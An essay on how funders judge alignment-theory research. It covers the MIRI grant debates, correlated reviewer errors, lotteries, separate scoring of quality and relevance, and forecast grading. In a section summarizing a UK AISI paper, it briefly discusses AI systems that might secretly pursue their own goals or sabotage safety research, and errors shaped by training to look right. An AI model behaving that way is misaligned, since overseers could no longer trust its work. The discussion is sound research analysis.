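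In *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Dewey estimated that if MIRI's research reached a high level of maturity, there was about a 10% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI.

The estimate started at about 20%, assuming few people did any other alignment research. Dewey doubted that the first advanced systems would fit MIRI's formal descriptions, and had found no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or even explain a problem in a working one. The estimate fell to 10% because Dewey preferred a rival approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that approach succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little.

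A 10% chance was enough for Dewey to be excited about funding some of this research, since hardly anyone else would pay for it. But Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether its approach was better than it looked, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. One commenter accepted the 10% but wanted a much larger programme, arguing that a one-in-ten chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe justifies employing everyone available.

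Dewey also counted it against the agenda that few AI researchers had become enthusiastic about it. But Dewey believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of rational choice, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, and blamed their lack of interest on social dynamics and poor communication. The same explanation could apply to AI researchers. Dewey thought it probably didn't, because the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, and people put off by an unfamiliar style would have been more dismissive. That is a fair reason to trust the reviewers' reading of the papers, but they could have understood the results and still misjudged where the research would lead.

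### Who chose the advisers?

A commenter on Dewey's essay noticed that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine-learning approach to alignment. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, a company committed to deep learning. The commenter saw no sign that the funder had used advisers similarly unsympathetic to OpenAI's approach when it made a grant to the company.

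Another commenter defended the choice of Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside MIRI, but agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant reflected badly on the funder. The first commenter replied by listing other people outside MIRI who could have helped.

The advisers were chosen for their skill in machine learning, which made them likely to agree about the deep-learning scenario, so their "strong consensus" on it should count for less than four independent opinions. They may still have been right. A panel of agent-foundations researchers would have had the opposite bias and a personal interest in the money.

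A related complaint was that the rival approach looked better partly because fewer people had tried to criticise it. One commenter guessed that MIRI's ideas had received at least ten times as much online discussion. The rival approach's leading advocate replied that it was easier to criticise usefully because it was more concrete and had reached the stage of code. Both points could be true. Reviewers comparing a heavily criticised agenda with a new one should ask how many serious critics each has had, since a short list of known objections may only mean that few people have looked for them.

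### One very positive review

In 2016 the funder planned an in-depth reassessment after two years. To renew its support then, it expected to need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for MIRI's research, impressive results from a newer machine-learning programme, or some other new benefit. Instead, it renewed after one year, granting $3.75 million over three years. The new rate of $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous one and about half of MIRI's budget.

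Open Philanthropy said its main reason for making a large grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's technical work because of most of its advisers' opinions.

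It was reasonable to give this review extra weight because logical induction was the one result that had gone without an external review in 2016. But the strength of a single enthusiastic review as evidence depends on how many people the funder consulted. If one qualified reviewer in ten would love a given piece of work whatever its merits, a funder who asks ten of them has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one enthusiast. The decision also resembled a golden ticket, and Wang's test on rejected papers gave no reason to think that a lone supporter sees what the others miss.

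But the funder claimed only that the case for MIRI's research having a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable was now much more robust. If that is the reason for a grant, one well-informed supporter is fairly good evidence, since it would be surprising for a brilliant idea to have none.

### The argument ten years later

Logical induction became MIRI's best-known result from this period, and groups such as Dovetail still work on agent foundations. But companies have since built their AI systems with deep learning, the scenario in which the funder's advisers expected MIRI's research to be least useful.

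In *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field, Richard Ngo defends agent foundations as the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific ideas. He reports that a logic professor called a 2013 paper by Christiano and others, on probability and truth, groundbreaking enough to belong in every logic textbook. He also praises work on decision theory and on cooperation between programs, but concedes that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes its depth obvious.

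Several readers were unconvinced. One had the impression that agent foundations had produced little. Another, whom a MIRI paper credits with its main result, called the subject extremely fun but saw little connection to the AI that companies are now developing. A third said that the people who bet on existing machine-learning methods had been proved right. Ngo partly agreed, but said that someone can be right that ordinary deep learning will lead to very capable AI and still be wrong about which research will make it safe.

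*Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020) summarises the debate over MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Because it seemed unclear what the two sides disagreed about, the summary describes several possible worlds, each with its own argument for the research and its own objections.

Time hasn't settled the matter, partly because the forecasts are hard to score. Dewey's 10% applied only if the research became mature, and it hasn't. The advisers' 20 years run until 2036. Supporters can also say that the theory never got a fair test, because only a handful of people worked on it while companies put enormous effort into deep learning. They may be right, but they could say the same however badly the research had gone.

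Even a clear failure would be weak evidence about who had the better judgement in 2016. Suppose a sceptic gave the agenda a 10% chance of success and a supporter gave it 40%. Failure is 90% likely on the sceptic's view and 60% likely on the supporter's, so it favours the sceptic by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then put 60% on the sceptic. A clear success would favour the supporter by 4 to 1. A funder that makes long-shot grants will see mostly failures, and would need many of them to learn whether its estimates were too high.

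### Hundreds of applications at a time

The Alignment Project's first round was very different from the MIRI review. UK AISI received about 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and rejected most of them based on the short first statement.

If each of 800 applications got the 100 hours that Dewey spent on MIRI, reviewing them would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Reviewing only the 101 on the shortlist this closely would take about five years. A programme with £27 million might be able to afford that, but it would not help the 700 applicants who had already been rejected.

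The funder helped shortlisted applicants with their plans, including their explanation of how the research would lead to safer AI. This may well produce better projects, but it also means that the expert reviewers at the second stage were partly reading the funder's own account of why each proposal mattered, which makes their opinion of its relevance less independent.

The 60 winners work in fields from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science, but UK AISI doesn't divide them into theory and experiment in its announcement. At least some projects are theoretical. In one, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what such systems should be designed to remember or forget. In another, a Stanford team will study a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might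 make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The team will test the method on real models, so reviewers can expect evidence that MIRI's theorems couldn't have provided. UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026.

AI companies supply part of the money. OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The questions commenters asked about the MIRI advisers also apply to these companies, because they may prefer research that fits the systems they already build.

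Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months through its 2025 *Request for Proposals*. It asked applicants for an initial statement of only 300 words and promised an answer within two weeks. Applicants who passed this stage then sent a full plan. For a small grant, the staff might need only that plan and a short video call.

Much of the selection happened before anyone applied, because the funder listed 21 research areas and said which it liked best. It acknowledged that the list favored areas its evaluators already knew and was not meant to rank the most important research. Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems had to meet the same high bar as conceptual work. Every project also had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. A proposal on logical uncertainty would probably have struggled under these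 rules, even if reviewers found no fault in it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines recommendations from several people. If each recommender in such a fund controls a share of the money, an unusual proposal needs only one strong supporter, as with a golden ticket. It is less likely to be funded if the fund averages their opinions.

Open Philanthropy also considered whether basic theory could produce anything useful in time, noting that research in a field without a paradigm often takes years or decades to yield practical techniques. It saw three ways such work might still help in time: AI could take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society could decide to slow its development, or AI assistants could do much of the remaining research themselves. The same theoretical proposal could be a good investment under one of these assumptions and worthless under another, and an applicant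 has little room in 300 words to say which one the project needs.

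## Which findings carry over to alignment theory

Nobody has tested whether the findings about medical panels, lotteries and people-based funding hold for alignment theory, so a funder has to infer it by checking whether alignment theory meets the conditions each finding depends on. On that basis, alignment panels are probably no better than medical panels at ranking good proposals or agreeing on which ones matter. It is more doubtful that the remedies carry over, because adding reviewers, drawing lots and judging researchers by their records all work best in a field with many experts and shared standards.

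| Condition | Medicine | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Many qualified reviewers | Forscher and colleagues recruited 412 for one study | Open Philanthropy found one external reviewer for MIRI's HOL paper |
| Shared standards | Accepted methods and a common aim, patients' health | Agreement about proofs, but not about relevance |
| Mostly competent applicants | Usually experienced researchers | Unclear, with a very mixed pool |
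| An outcome measure | Citations, and in principle health | None that the different schools accept |
| Enough grants to learn from | 137,215 in the largest study | 60 in the Alignment Project's first round, only some of them theory |

### Ranking near the funding line

At NIH, scores between the 3rd and 20th percentiles hardly predicted citations, largely because the results of individual projects vary so much. Results should vary widely in alignment theory too. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applications, so its final choices were also among proposals that had already impressed somebody. We can fairly safely infer that the order of proposals near an alignment funder's cutoff is mostly noise.

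The strength of the relationship between review scores and outcomes doesn't carry over, because the NIH figures are correlations with citations and alignment theory has no agreed outcome measure. In alignment theory, the correlation between review scores and the eventual value of the research could be 0.3, zero, or even negative if reviewers dislike the most useful ideas. NIH proposals with the very best scores did succeed more often, but an alignment theory proposal in the top 2% may only be one that the panel's own school of thought admires.

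That reviewers predict outcomes poorly also doesn't mean the proposals near the cutoff are equally good. One could be worth a hundred times as much as the others without any reviewer being able to tell.

### Low agreement

Low agreement among reviewers about whether a proposal matters is the finding most likely to carry over to alignment theory, though this is an inference. Researchers can measure agreement without measuring outcomes, so this finding depends on fewer assumptions. In most studies, a single review had a reliability of about 0.2 to 0.3, whether the reviewers were reading medical or social-science proposals or finished machine-learning papers. Those fields have more settled standards than alignment theory, so there is no obvious reason why alignment reviewers would agree better about whether a proposal matters. They would probably agree much better about whether a proof is correct.

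An alignment panel drawn from a single school of thought could show better agreement than a medical one just because its members share an outlook. For example, the strongest consensus among Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI came from people who all leaned towards machine learning. A funder could test for this by asking two panels from different parts of the field to score the same fifty proposals separately.

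The standard remedy for low agreement among reviewers is to add more of them, and the Norwegian funders would have needed 8 to 14 per application. Some parts of alignment theory may not have that many available. The external reviewer of MIRI's HOL paper thought about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, and a funder has to exclude anyone applying for the money or working with an applicant. Even when enough people are available, extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes.

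### Errors that reviewers share

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that part of each reviewer's error is common to all of them, perhaps because they learned the same rule of thumb, and the rest is personal. Set the total variance of one reviewer's error to 1, and let c be the variance of the common part. Then c is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Averaging k reviews divides the variance of the personal part by k and leaves the common part alone, so the error variance of the average is

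c + (1 − c)/k.

If the correlation c between reviewers' errors is 0.3, averaging ten reviewers' ratings reduces the error variance to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of a single reviewer's, compared with 0.1 if their errors were independent. A hundred reviewers reduce it to 0.307, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.3.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In this example, the ten reviewers are equivalent to 1/0.37, or about 2.7, independent reviewers. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of AI judges.

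In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven developers judge how two sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. Each of the 1,000 items had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single model did about as well as the panel's majority vote.

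Kohli could calculate the correlation because the human answers served as a key. Alignment funders have no key, and reviewers' scores can't replace one.

Agreement between reviewers does put an upper limit on c, however. Shared errors make scores agree, so c can't be larger than the reliability of a single review, as long as the errors are unrelated to the true value of the proposals. With reliabilities of 0.2 to 0.3, c is at most about 0.3, and it would be that high only if all the agreement came from shared errors. If the reliability is 0.25 and half of the agreement comes from shared errors, c is about 0.14, and adding reviewers would still be quite useful.

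A panel from one school could be much worse. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, plus noise. Opinions become more alike when the pieces of evidence are correlated and when experts weight them similarly, as people with the same training may do. The paper cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between opinions, not errors, and experts who are all correct will also agree.

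The next table applies the same arithmetic to a small field with three schools of thought. It uses invented values for the correlation between reviewers' errors, 0.6 within a school and 0.1 between schools.

| Panel | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.00 |
| Twelve reviewers from one school | 0.63 |
| One reviewer from each of three schools | 0.40 |
| Four reviewers from each of three schools | 0.30 |

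Three reviewers from different schools do better than twelve from the same one. A formula by Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu describe, shows that this variety can even be worth some loss of individual accuracy. If five reviewers' scores each correlate at 0.40 with the true value and at 0.5 with one another, their average correlates at 0.52 with the true value. If each reviewer's scores correlate at only 0.35 with the true value but at 0.2 with the other reviewers' scores, the average correlates at 0.58 with the true value.

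The table assumes that every school makes errors of the same size. A confused school would add noise, so the funder would want to leave it out. But the funder would first have to decide which schools are confused, and it was hoping the panel would help with that.

### Lotteries

A partial lottery needs a threshold for entry. Alignment reviewers could probably agree on a threshold for mathematical skill, but adding relevance would reopen the argument between the sceptic and the enthusiast. If proposals needed majority support to enter the draw, the largest school's mistakes would determine which ones were eligible.

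A funder could instead admit every competent proposal. That would do little harm if the scores barely correlate with the proposals' value, but nobody knows whether that is true. Nor does anyone know whether alignment reviewers tend to recognise the rare, very valuable proposals or mark them down.

The savings in applicants' time are doubtful elsewhere and would probably be small at the Alignment Project, which asks most applicants for no more than 1,000 words.

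When reviewers from several schools of thought cannot decide between a few proposals, choosing by lottery seems about as reasonable in alignment theory as in medicine. The case for a lottery among all proposals above a threshold carries over poorly, because it assumes the schools could agree on a threshold. Both conclusions are inferences, since no lottery trial has involved a field like alignment theory.

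### Funding people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose established life scientists, whose results other laboratories can test and use. Alignment theorists rarely have a record of tested results, and with so few funders, one early grant can account for much of a CV. Choosing people instead of projects means judging whether a person chooses good problems, which is no easier than judging whether one problem is relevant.

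The terms of these awards look more promising. The freedom to change plans should be more valuable in a field where researchers are still searching for definitions than in one with settled methods. This inference is weaker than the ones about ranking and agreement, because even in medicine nobody has measured the effect of the terms alone.

### Choosing directions as a task without clear criteria

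Researchers at UK AISI, which runs the Alignment Project, argue that human judgement errs systematically on some alignment research tasks, including choosing what to work on (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, mainly examines a plan to hand this research over to AI systems. Each generation of AI would help produce evidence about whether the next one is safe. People and AI systems would then combine the evidence into a probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues think this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research.

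The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to check. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even without being able to define a bus. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones that people tend to get wrong in systematic ways.

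Bowkis and colleagues emphasise two of these: deciding how much a test of a substitute, such as a weaker model, reveals about the system that matters, and combining pieces of evidence that rely on the same assumptions. A footnote adds the task of steering a body of research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Funders do much the same job, and Bowkis and colleagues compare the people who would oversee a largely automated research programme to a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant.

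Bowkis and colleagues support the claim about human judgement with examples from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people could test its hypotheses, and Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in psychology. In alignment, people might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after they had released a dangerous system.

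Bowkis and colleagues say that both people and AI systems make these errors, but they expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. This is partly because training on human feedback rewards AI systems for work that looks right, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people miss. Grant competitions have a milder version of this problem, since applicants learn from a handful of rejections and get much less practice at making work look right than an AI system does in training. High scores still go partly to proposals whose flaws the panel overlooked. If half of the variance in a panel's average scores is error, a proposal that scores two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the typical proposal.

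Another reason is that AI systems with the same training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Theorists from the same school may too, and Bowkis and colleagues list shared biases among human reviewers as a source of correlated error. Their other reasons apply less to people. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, produce more research than anyone can read, and use arguments that no person can follow.

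The most alarming part of the argument, that a company trusting a wrong safety assessment may get no second chance, carries over least. A funder that backs the wrong research direction loses money and some years, and other researchers can still point out the mistake. The evidence of systematic error is also weak for this purpose. It's easy to find cases where experts were wrong, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that science has generally progressed anyway. Nobody has shown that alignment reviewers are biased in a particular direction, and a funder can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

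One reader of the paper raised a different objection, that people who know some evidence is unreliable will discount it, and so will mostly stay close to their earlier opinions instead of becoming overconfident. This is plausible, but it doesn't help grant applicants much, because reviewers who discount a proposal they can't assess will fall back on their existing opinion of its research direction, which probably depends on their school of thought.

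### The dispute over outside experts

If alignment researchers share errors, a funder might look for reviewers outside the field. People argued about this at length after Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI in 2017. An academic philosopher of science started the argument by objecting that the funder had relied on one anonymous reviewer of logical induction and would not publish the reviewer's reasoning.

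The critic was willing to assume that AI safety deserved funding, but argued that an important topic doesn't make every project on it worthwhile. Applicants still have to show workable methods and the skill to use them. More than one expert should judge this, since a single reviewer may be biased or miss something. The critic thought the same standards applied to new fields. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, the theory had serious problems and Wegener was too confident of it, but it already offered clear lines of research. MIRI's work used decision theory and machine learning, so specialists in those subjects could check its methods. The critic warned that without any general standards, cranks could also defend their work by calling it pre-paradigmatic.

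A defender of the grant replied that Open Philanthropy would have used a panel for a mainstream machine-learning topic. But as the defender understood the funder's position, nobody had the relevant expertise on how advanced AI would develop, and machine-learning researchers were better at judging what would be practical in the near term. The critic wanted an open call for proposals that stated the exact questions and set milestones, with perhaps five years of funding before the funder decided whether to give more. The defender liked the idea of stating the questions but thought it would be very hard, because researchers had not yet found a formal way to do it. An open call might also lead existing teams to describe their current work in the funder's vocabulary. The critic answered that if nobody could specify the problems, it was unclear why the research was worth funding yet.

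The critic has the better case on methods and competence. In 2016, outside computer scientists found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs and pointed out earlier work on the same problem, without needing a theory of advanced AI. The defender is right that no outside group has a record of good judgement on relevance, but the funder's staff and its single reviewer had none either, so the lack of a record is no reason to prefer them to a panel.

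Both sides also overstated their case. Continental drift favors the critic's standard because geologists eventually accepted the theory. The standard needs to be tested on theories that offered clear lines of research but led nowhere. The defender's claim that the questions were unspecified is too broad, since MIRI had stated the problem of logical uncertainty clearly enough for outsiders to compare attempted solutions. It was much harder to specify how a solution would make an AI system safer.

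### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In some of these disagreements, people may be answering different questions. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, notes that it's often unclear why scientists disagree about competing theories, because "choosing" a theory can mean several things. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true or well supported by the evidence, and pursuing it, which means working to develop it. Someone can reasonably pursue a theory while doubting that it's true.

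Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that accepting a theory and pursuing it have different standards. An analogy is a weak reason to accept a theory but can be a good reason to investigate it. If two rival theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists have trouble identifying the better one, but they can still pursue both. A theory also has to promise something that would make the effort of pursuing it worthwhile, so the standards for pursuit aren't simply lower.

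A reviewer who rejects a proposal because its theory is probably wrong has judged only whether to accept the theory, and research on it may still be worth funding. Dewey could, without contradiction, give MIRI's agenda only a 10% chance of helping and still want to fund some of it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a theory worth pursuing. Laudan suggested that it's rational to pursue a research tradition that is making progress on problems faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised this rule with particular attention to cognitive science, whose prospects were then controversial. The rule wouldn't help an alignment panel much either, since the schools of alignment research disagree about which problems anyone has solved.

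Duerr and Fischer propose weighing a theory's expected benefits, such as explanatory power and coherence with other knowledge, against the drawbacks of working on it. Reviewers may weigh these differently, but each reviewer's weighting must be consistent with their judgements about comparable cases. For example, someone who dismisses a theorem about AI agents because it assumes unlimited computing time should be able to say why a similar objection wouldn't have ruled out Turing's theory of computation, which assumes unlimited memory.

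Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer (2012), in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, add that whether a theory is worth pursuing depends on who would pursue it and which goals it is judged against. The external reviewer who admired MIRI's HOL paper and the adviser who found it unexciting may not have disagreed, because one was judging its contribution to logic and the other its contribution to safety. It can also be rational for a field to have a few people working on an unlikely idea, even if working on it would be a bad choice for most of its members. A funder therefore has to tell reviewers which goals to consider, and whether to judge the proposal as a career choice for the applicant or as one part of the field's work.

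Šešelja and colleagues also distinguish judging proposals individually from judging them as a package. If the best proposal would use up the whole budget, two slightly less promising ones may be a better choice together. Packages can also differ in risk. Suppose a funder makes ten grants in alignment theory, each with an independent 10% chance of producing something useful. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Now suppose that all ten projects rely on the same assumption about advanced AI, which has a 20% chance of being right, and that if it is right, each project has an independent 50% chance of success. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, so a reviewer who scores the proposals one at a time has no reason to change the scores. But the probability that at least one succeeds falls to just under 20%.

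## Separate questions, forecasts, staged grants and prizes

A funder that can't find reviewers without shared biases can still score quality and relevance separately, collect forecasts and check them later, pay grants in stages, or award prizes for results that researchers have already obtained.

Scoring each question separately takes little effort and has some experimental support. A funder can use forecasts to check how well its reviewers predict the next few years, but not whether they can tell which theories will make AI safer. Staged grants and prizes depend on the funder setting good targets, which are hard to choose in alignment theory.

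### Scoring quality and relevance separately

In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked some people about the quality of the research and others about its relevance. A funder could do the same for every theoretical proposal on its shortlist. Mathematicians would estimate the chance that the applicant proves the theorem. Alignment researchers from several schools would take the theorem as proved and estimate the chance that its assumptions fit real systems. Neither group would see the other's estimates until both had finished, because a reviewer who admires a proof may overrate its relevance.

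NIH once refused to replace overall ratings with separate ratings for each criterion, saying that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Some participants gave each conference talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. The separate ratings produced higher agreement in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. Separate ratings also produced higher agreement for posters, but that difference was not significant.

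Some of that gain comes from adding five ratings together, because careless errors can cancel in the total. It's still a gain in agreement, but the raters could have agreed more closely on the wrong answer.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had participants rate colleges and job applicants both overall and on separate criteria. The separate ratings generally reflected the listed facts more closely, but participants preferred to give an overall rating. One suggested reason is that an overall rating makes it easier to use criteria that shouldn't count without saying so.

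There is less evidence from real funding programmes. Technopolis' *Review of Peer Review* (2023), written for the British public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), reports that funders who gave scientific merit and impact equal weight were satisfied that panels followed the instructions. A Dutch programme that assessed researchers' records first and their full proposals later reduced the time reviewers spent by 25%. Neither result shows that the funders chose better research. UKRI announced in 2026 that it would test its own weighted scheme.

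Weights can go badly wrong in alignment theory, where a proposal needs both a correct theorem and realistic assumptions. Here are two invented proposals.

| Proposal | Chance of a proof | Chance the assumptions fit | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

A funder that averages the two numbers picks A, although B is about three and a half times as likely to produce a theorem that applies to anything. The Dutch approach of applying criteria in sequence could also favor A, because B might lose on mathematical promise before anyone considered its assumptions. Funders should multiply these estimates, or at least set a minimum for each. The Cooperative AI Foundation, an AI safety funder, already seems to treat relevance as a separate hurdle. Its *Proposal Writing Guidelines* say that a common reason otherwise well-written proposals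 fail is that reviewers can't see why the project would matter to society.

It may also help to give each reviewer one question about many proposals instead of every question about a few. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, asked 200 online workers to guess which fifth of a large applicant pool each score belonged to. Workers who saw 20 scores were off by 0.84 fifths on average, compared with 1.14 for workers who saw five. The researchers doubt that peer review can usually be split this way, because a reviewer has to read the whole paper. A theory proposal may be easier to split, because someone judging relevance needs the theorem and its assumptions but can skip the proof strategy, provided a specialist has listed the assumptions in plain language.

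Panels can also keep the questions separate during the meeting. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a summary of a method from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, recommends making the assessments independently and then discussing them one at a time before the decision. Everyone would then know what the sceptic and the enthusiast from the earlier example disagreed about, though the two would still disagree by a factor of fifteen.

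### Forecasts with a date on them

A forecast can be tested if it gives a probability for an event that somebody will be able to check by a certain date, whereas a reviewer's opinion that a proposal is "promising" can never turn out false. The standard measure for grading such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

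For a theory proposal, one reviewer's forecasts might look like this.

| Event by the end of 2029 (invented) | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant posts a complete proof of the main lemma | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Somebody publishes a counterexample to the main conjecture | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A group with no ties to the applicant uses the new definition | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

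This reviewer's average is about 0.21. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. A reviewer who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse 0.25 if they report 90% or 50%. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other gives them a reason to hide their own views. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) criticises a US National Science Foundation pilot that gave bonuses for review quality, because the bonuses discouraged reviewers from supporting a risky proposal if they expected the rest of the group to dislike it.

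### A funder grades itself

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach forecasts to the grants they recommend. They had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, and Prieto (*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, 2022) analysed the 743 that had been scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50% to every forecast.

Forecasters can be judged on calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. Someone who says 50% about every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Open Philanthropy's staff were well calibrated, but they had trouble telling which grants would meet their targets. Their resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. With perfect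 calibration, that resolution would have given a Brier score of 0.213 (0.25 − 0.037), and miscalibration added only about 0.004.

Prieto passes on an explanation from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, that good resolution takes research into each question and that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. More effort might help, but Prieto is unsure whether it would be worth the time. The analysis also found overconfidence in forecasts above 90%, where little more than half of the events happened, but there were only eight such forecasts.

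The record has other weaknesses. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and may have judged ambiguous outcomes in their own favor. About 45% of the forecasts that had come due had not been scored true or false, often because staff wait to score them until the grant comes up for renewal. Longer-term forecasts were about as accurate as short-term ones, probably because staff choose easier questions for distant dates. The charity evaluator GiveWell also scored reasonably well on 198 resolved forecasts, but still had a lot of work to do to make forecasting useful for its research.

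Many of Open Philanthropy's forecasts are about things like hiring staff or opening an office. One published example gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will call a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A funder of theory could use forecasts like that, but they predict an opinion, and an expert from the same school of thought may share the forecaster's mistakes.

An individual reviewer also needs a long record before scores can reliably separate skill from luck. A good reviewer who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time has an expected score only 0.04 better than someone who always says 50%, while the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.18. It takes about 84 events for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. At five events per proposal, that is 17 funded proposals, more than most alignment reviewers will see resolved in several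 years. By pooling forecasts across reviewers, the funder could assess its process sooner, but it could not tell which reviewers to invite back.

### How well experts predict research

Experts' predictions about consumer behaviour, investments and geopolitics are rarely better than those of basic algorithms, according to the literature review in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024).

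Franzoni and colleagues then studied 16,636 reviewer evaluations of 5,769 grant proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They measured expertise by how closely a reviewer's publications resembled the proposal, and compared scores with publications, citations and wider attention at least five years later. Overall, the scores predicted these outcomes poorly, but those from reviewers who knew the proposal's subject were strong predictors. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over the decision, but their scores were no more predictive.

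The experts' lowest scores were accurate, but they made large errors when they were enthusiastic, often overrating the proposals they loved. Experts may exaggerate the importance of their own subject or promote it deliberately, though the study didn't test these explanations. The finding complicates the idea of giving golden tickets only to specialists.

It also makes separate scoring harder to design. Because specialists are enthusiastic about their own subject, a funder has reason to ask someone else about relevance, but outsiders' scores predicted nothing. The funder could replace a biased judgement with an uninformed one. Alignment researchers who know the area but work on a rival approach are probably the best compromise, since they understand the claims and have no reason to inflate them.

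These results depend on a statistical correction, because Franzoni and colleagues could observe outcomes only for funded proposals. The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded but is unrelated to the quality of the research. This assumption seems plausible but is hard to check.

### Milestones and final value

A forecast about whether an applicant will prove a lemma next year mostly tests how well the reviewer can judge the applicant's ability. In the earlier example, the sceptic and the enthusiast disagreed as much after the theorem was proved as they had before. A reviewer could therefore have an excellent Brier score on lemmas and still be very bad at choosing research agendas.

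Forecasting a proposal's final value directly doesn't work well either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track records of forecasts covering ten years or more and learned little, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge. "This theory will help align advanced AI" would also be too vague.

A funder can learn more by choosing events whose likelihood its reviewers disagree about. Suppose the enthusiast gives a 60% chance that an independent group will find the theorem's assumptions approximately true of some trained network by 2030, and the sceptic gives 10%. Such a finding would favour the enthusiast by 6 to 1, and its absence by 2030 would favour the sceptic by 0.9 / 0.4, or about 2 to 1. The finding would not itself make AI safer, but it is more closely related to safety than the lemma is.

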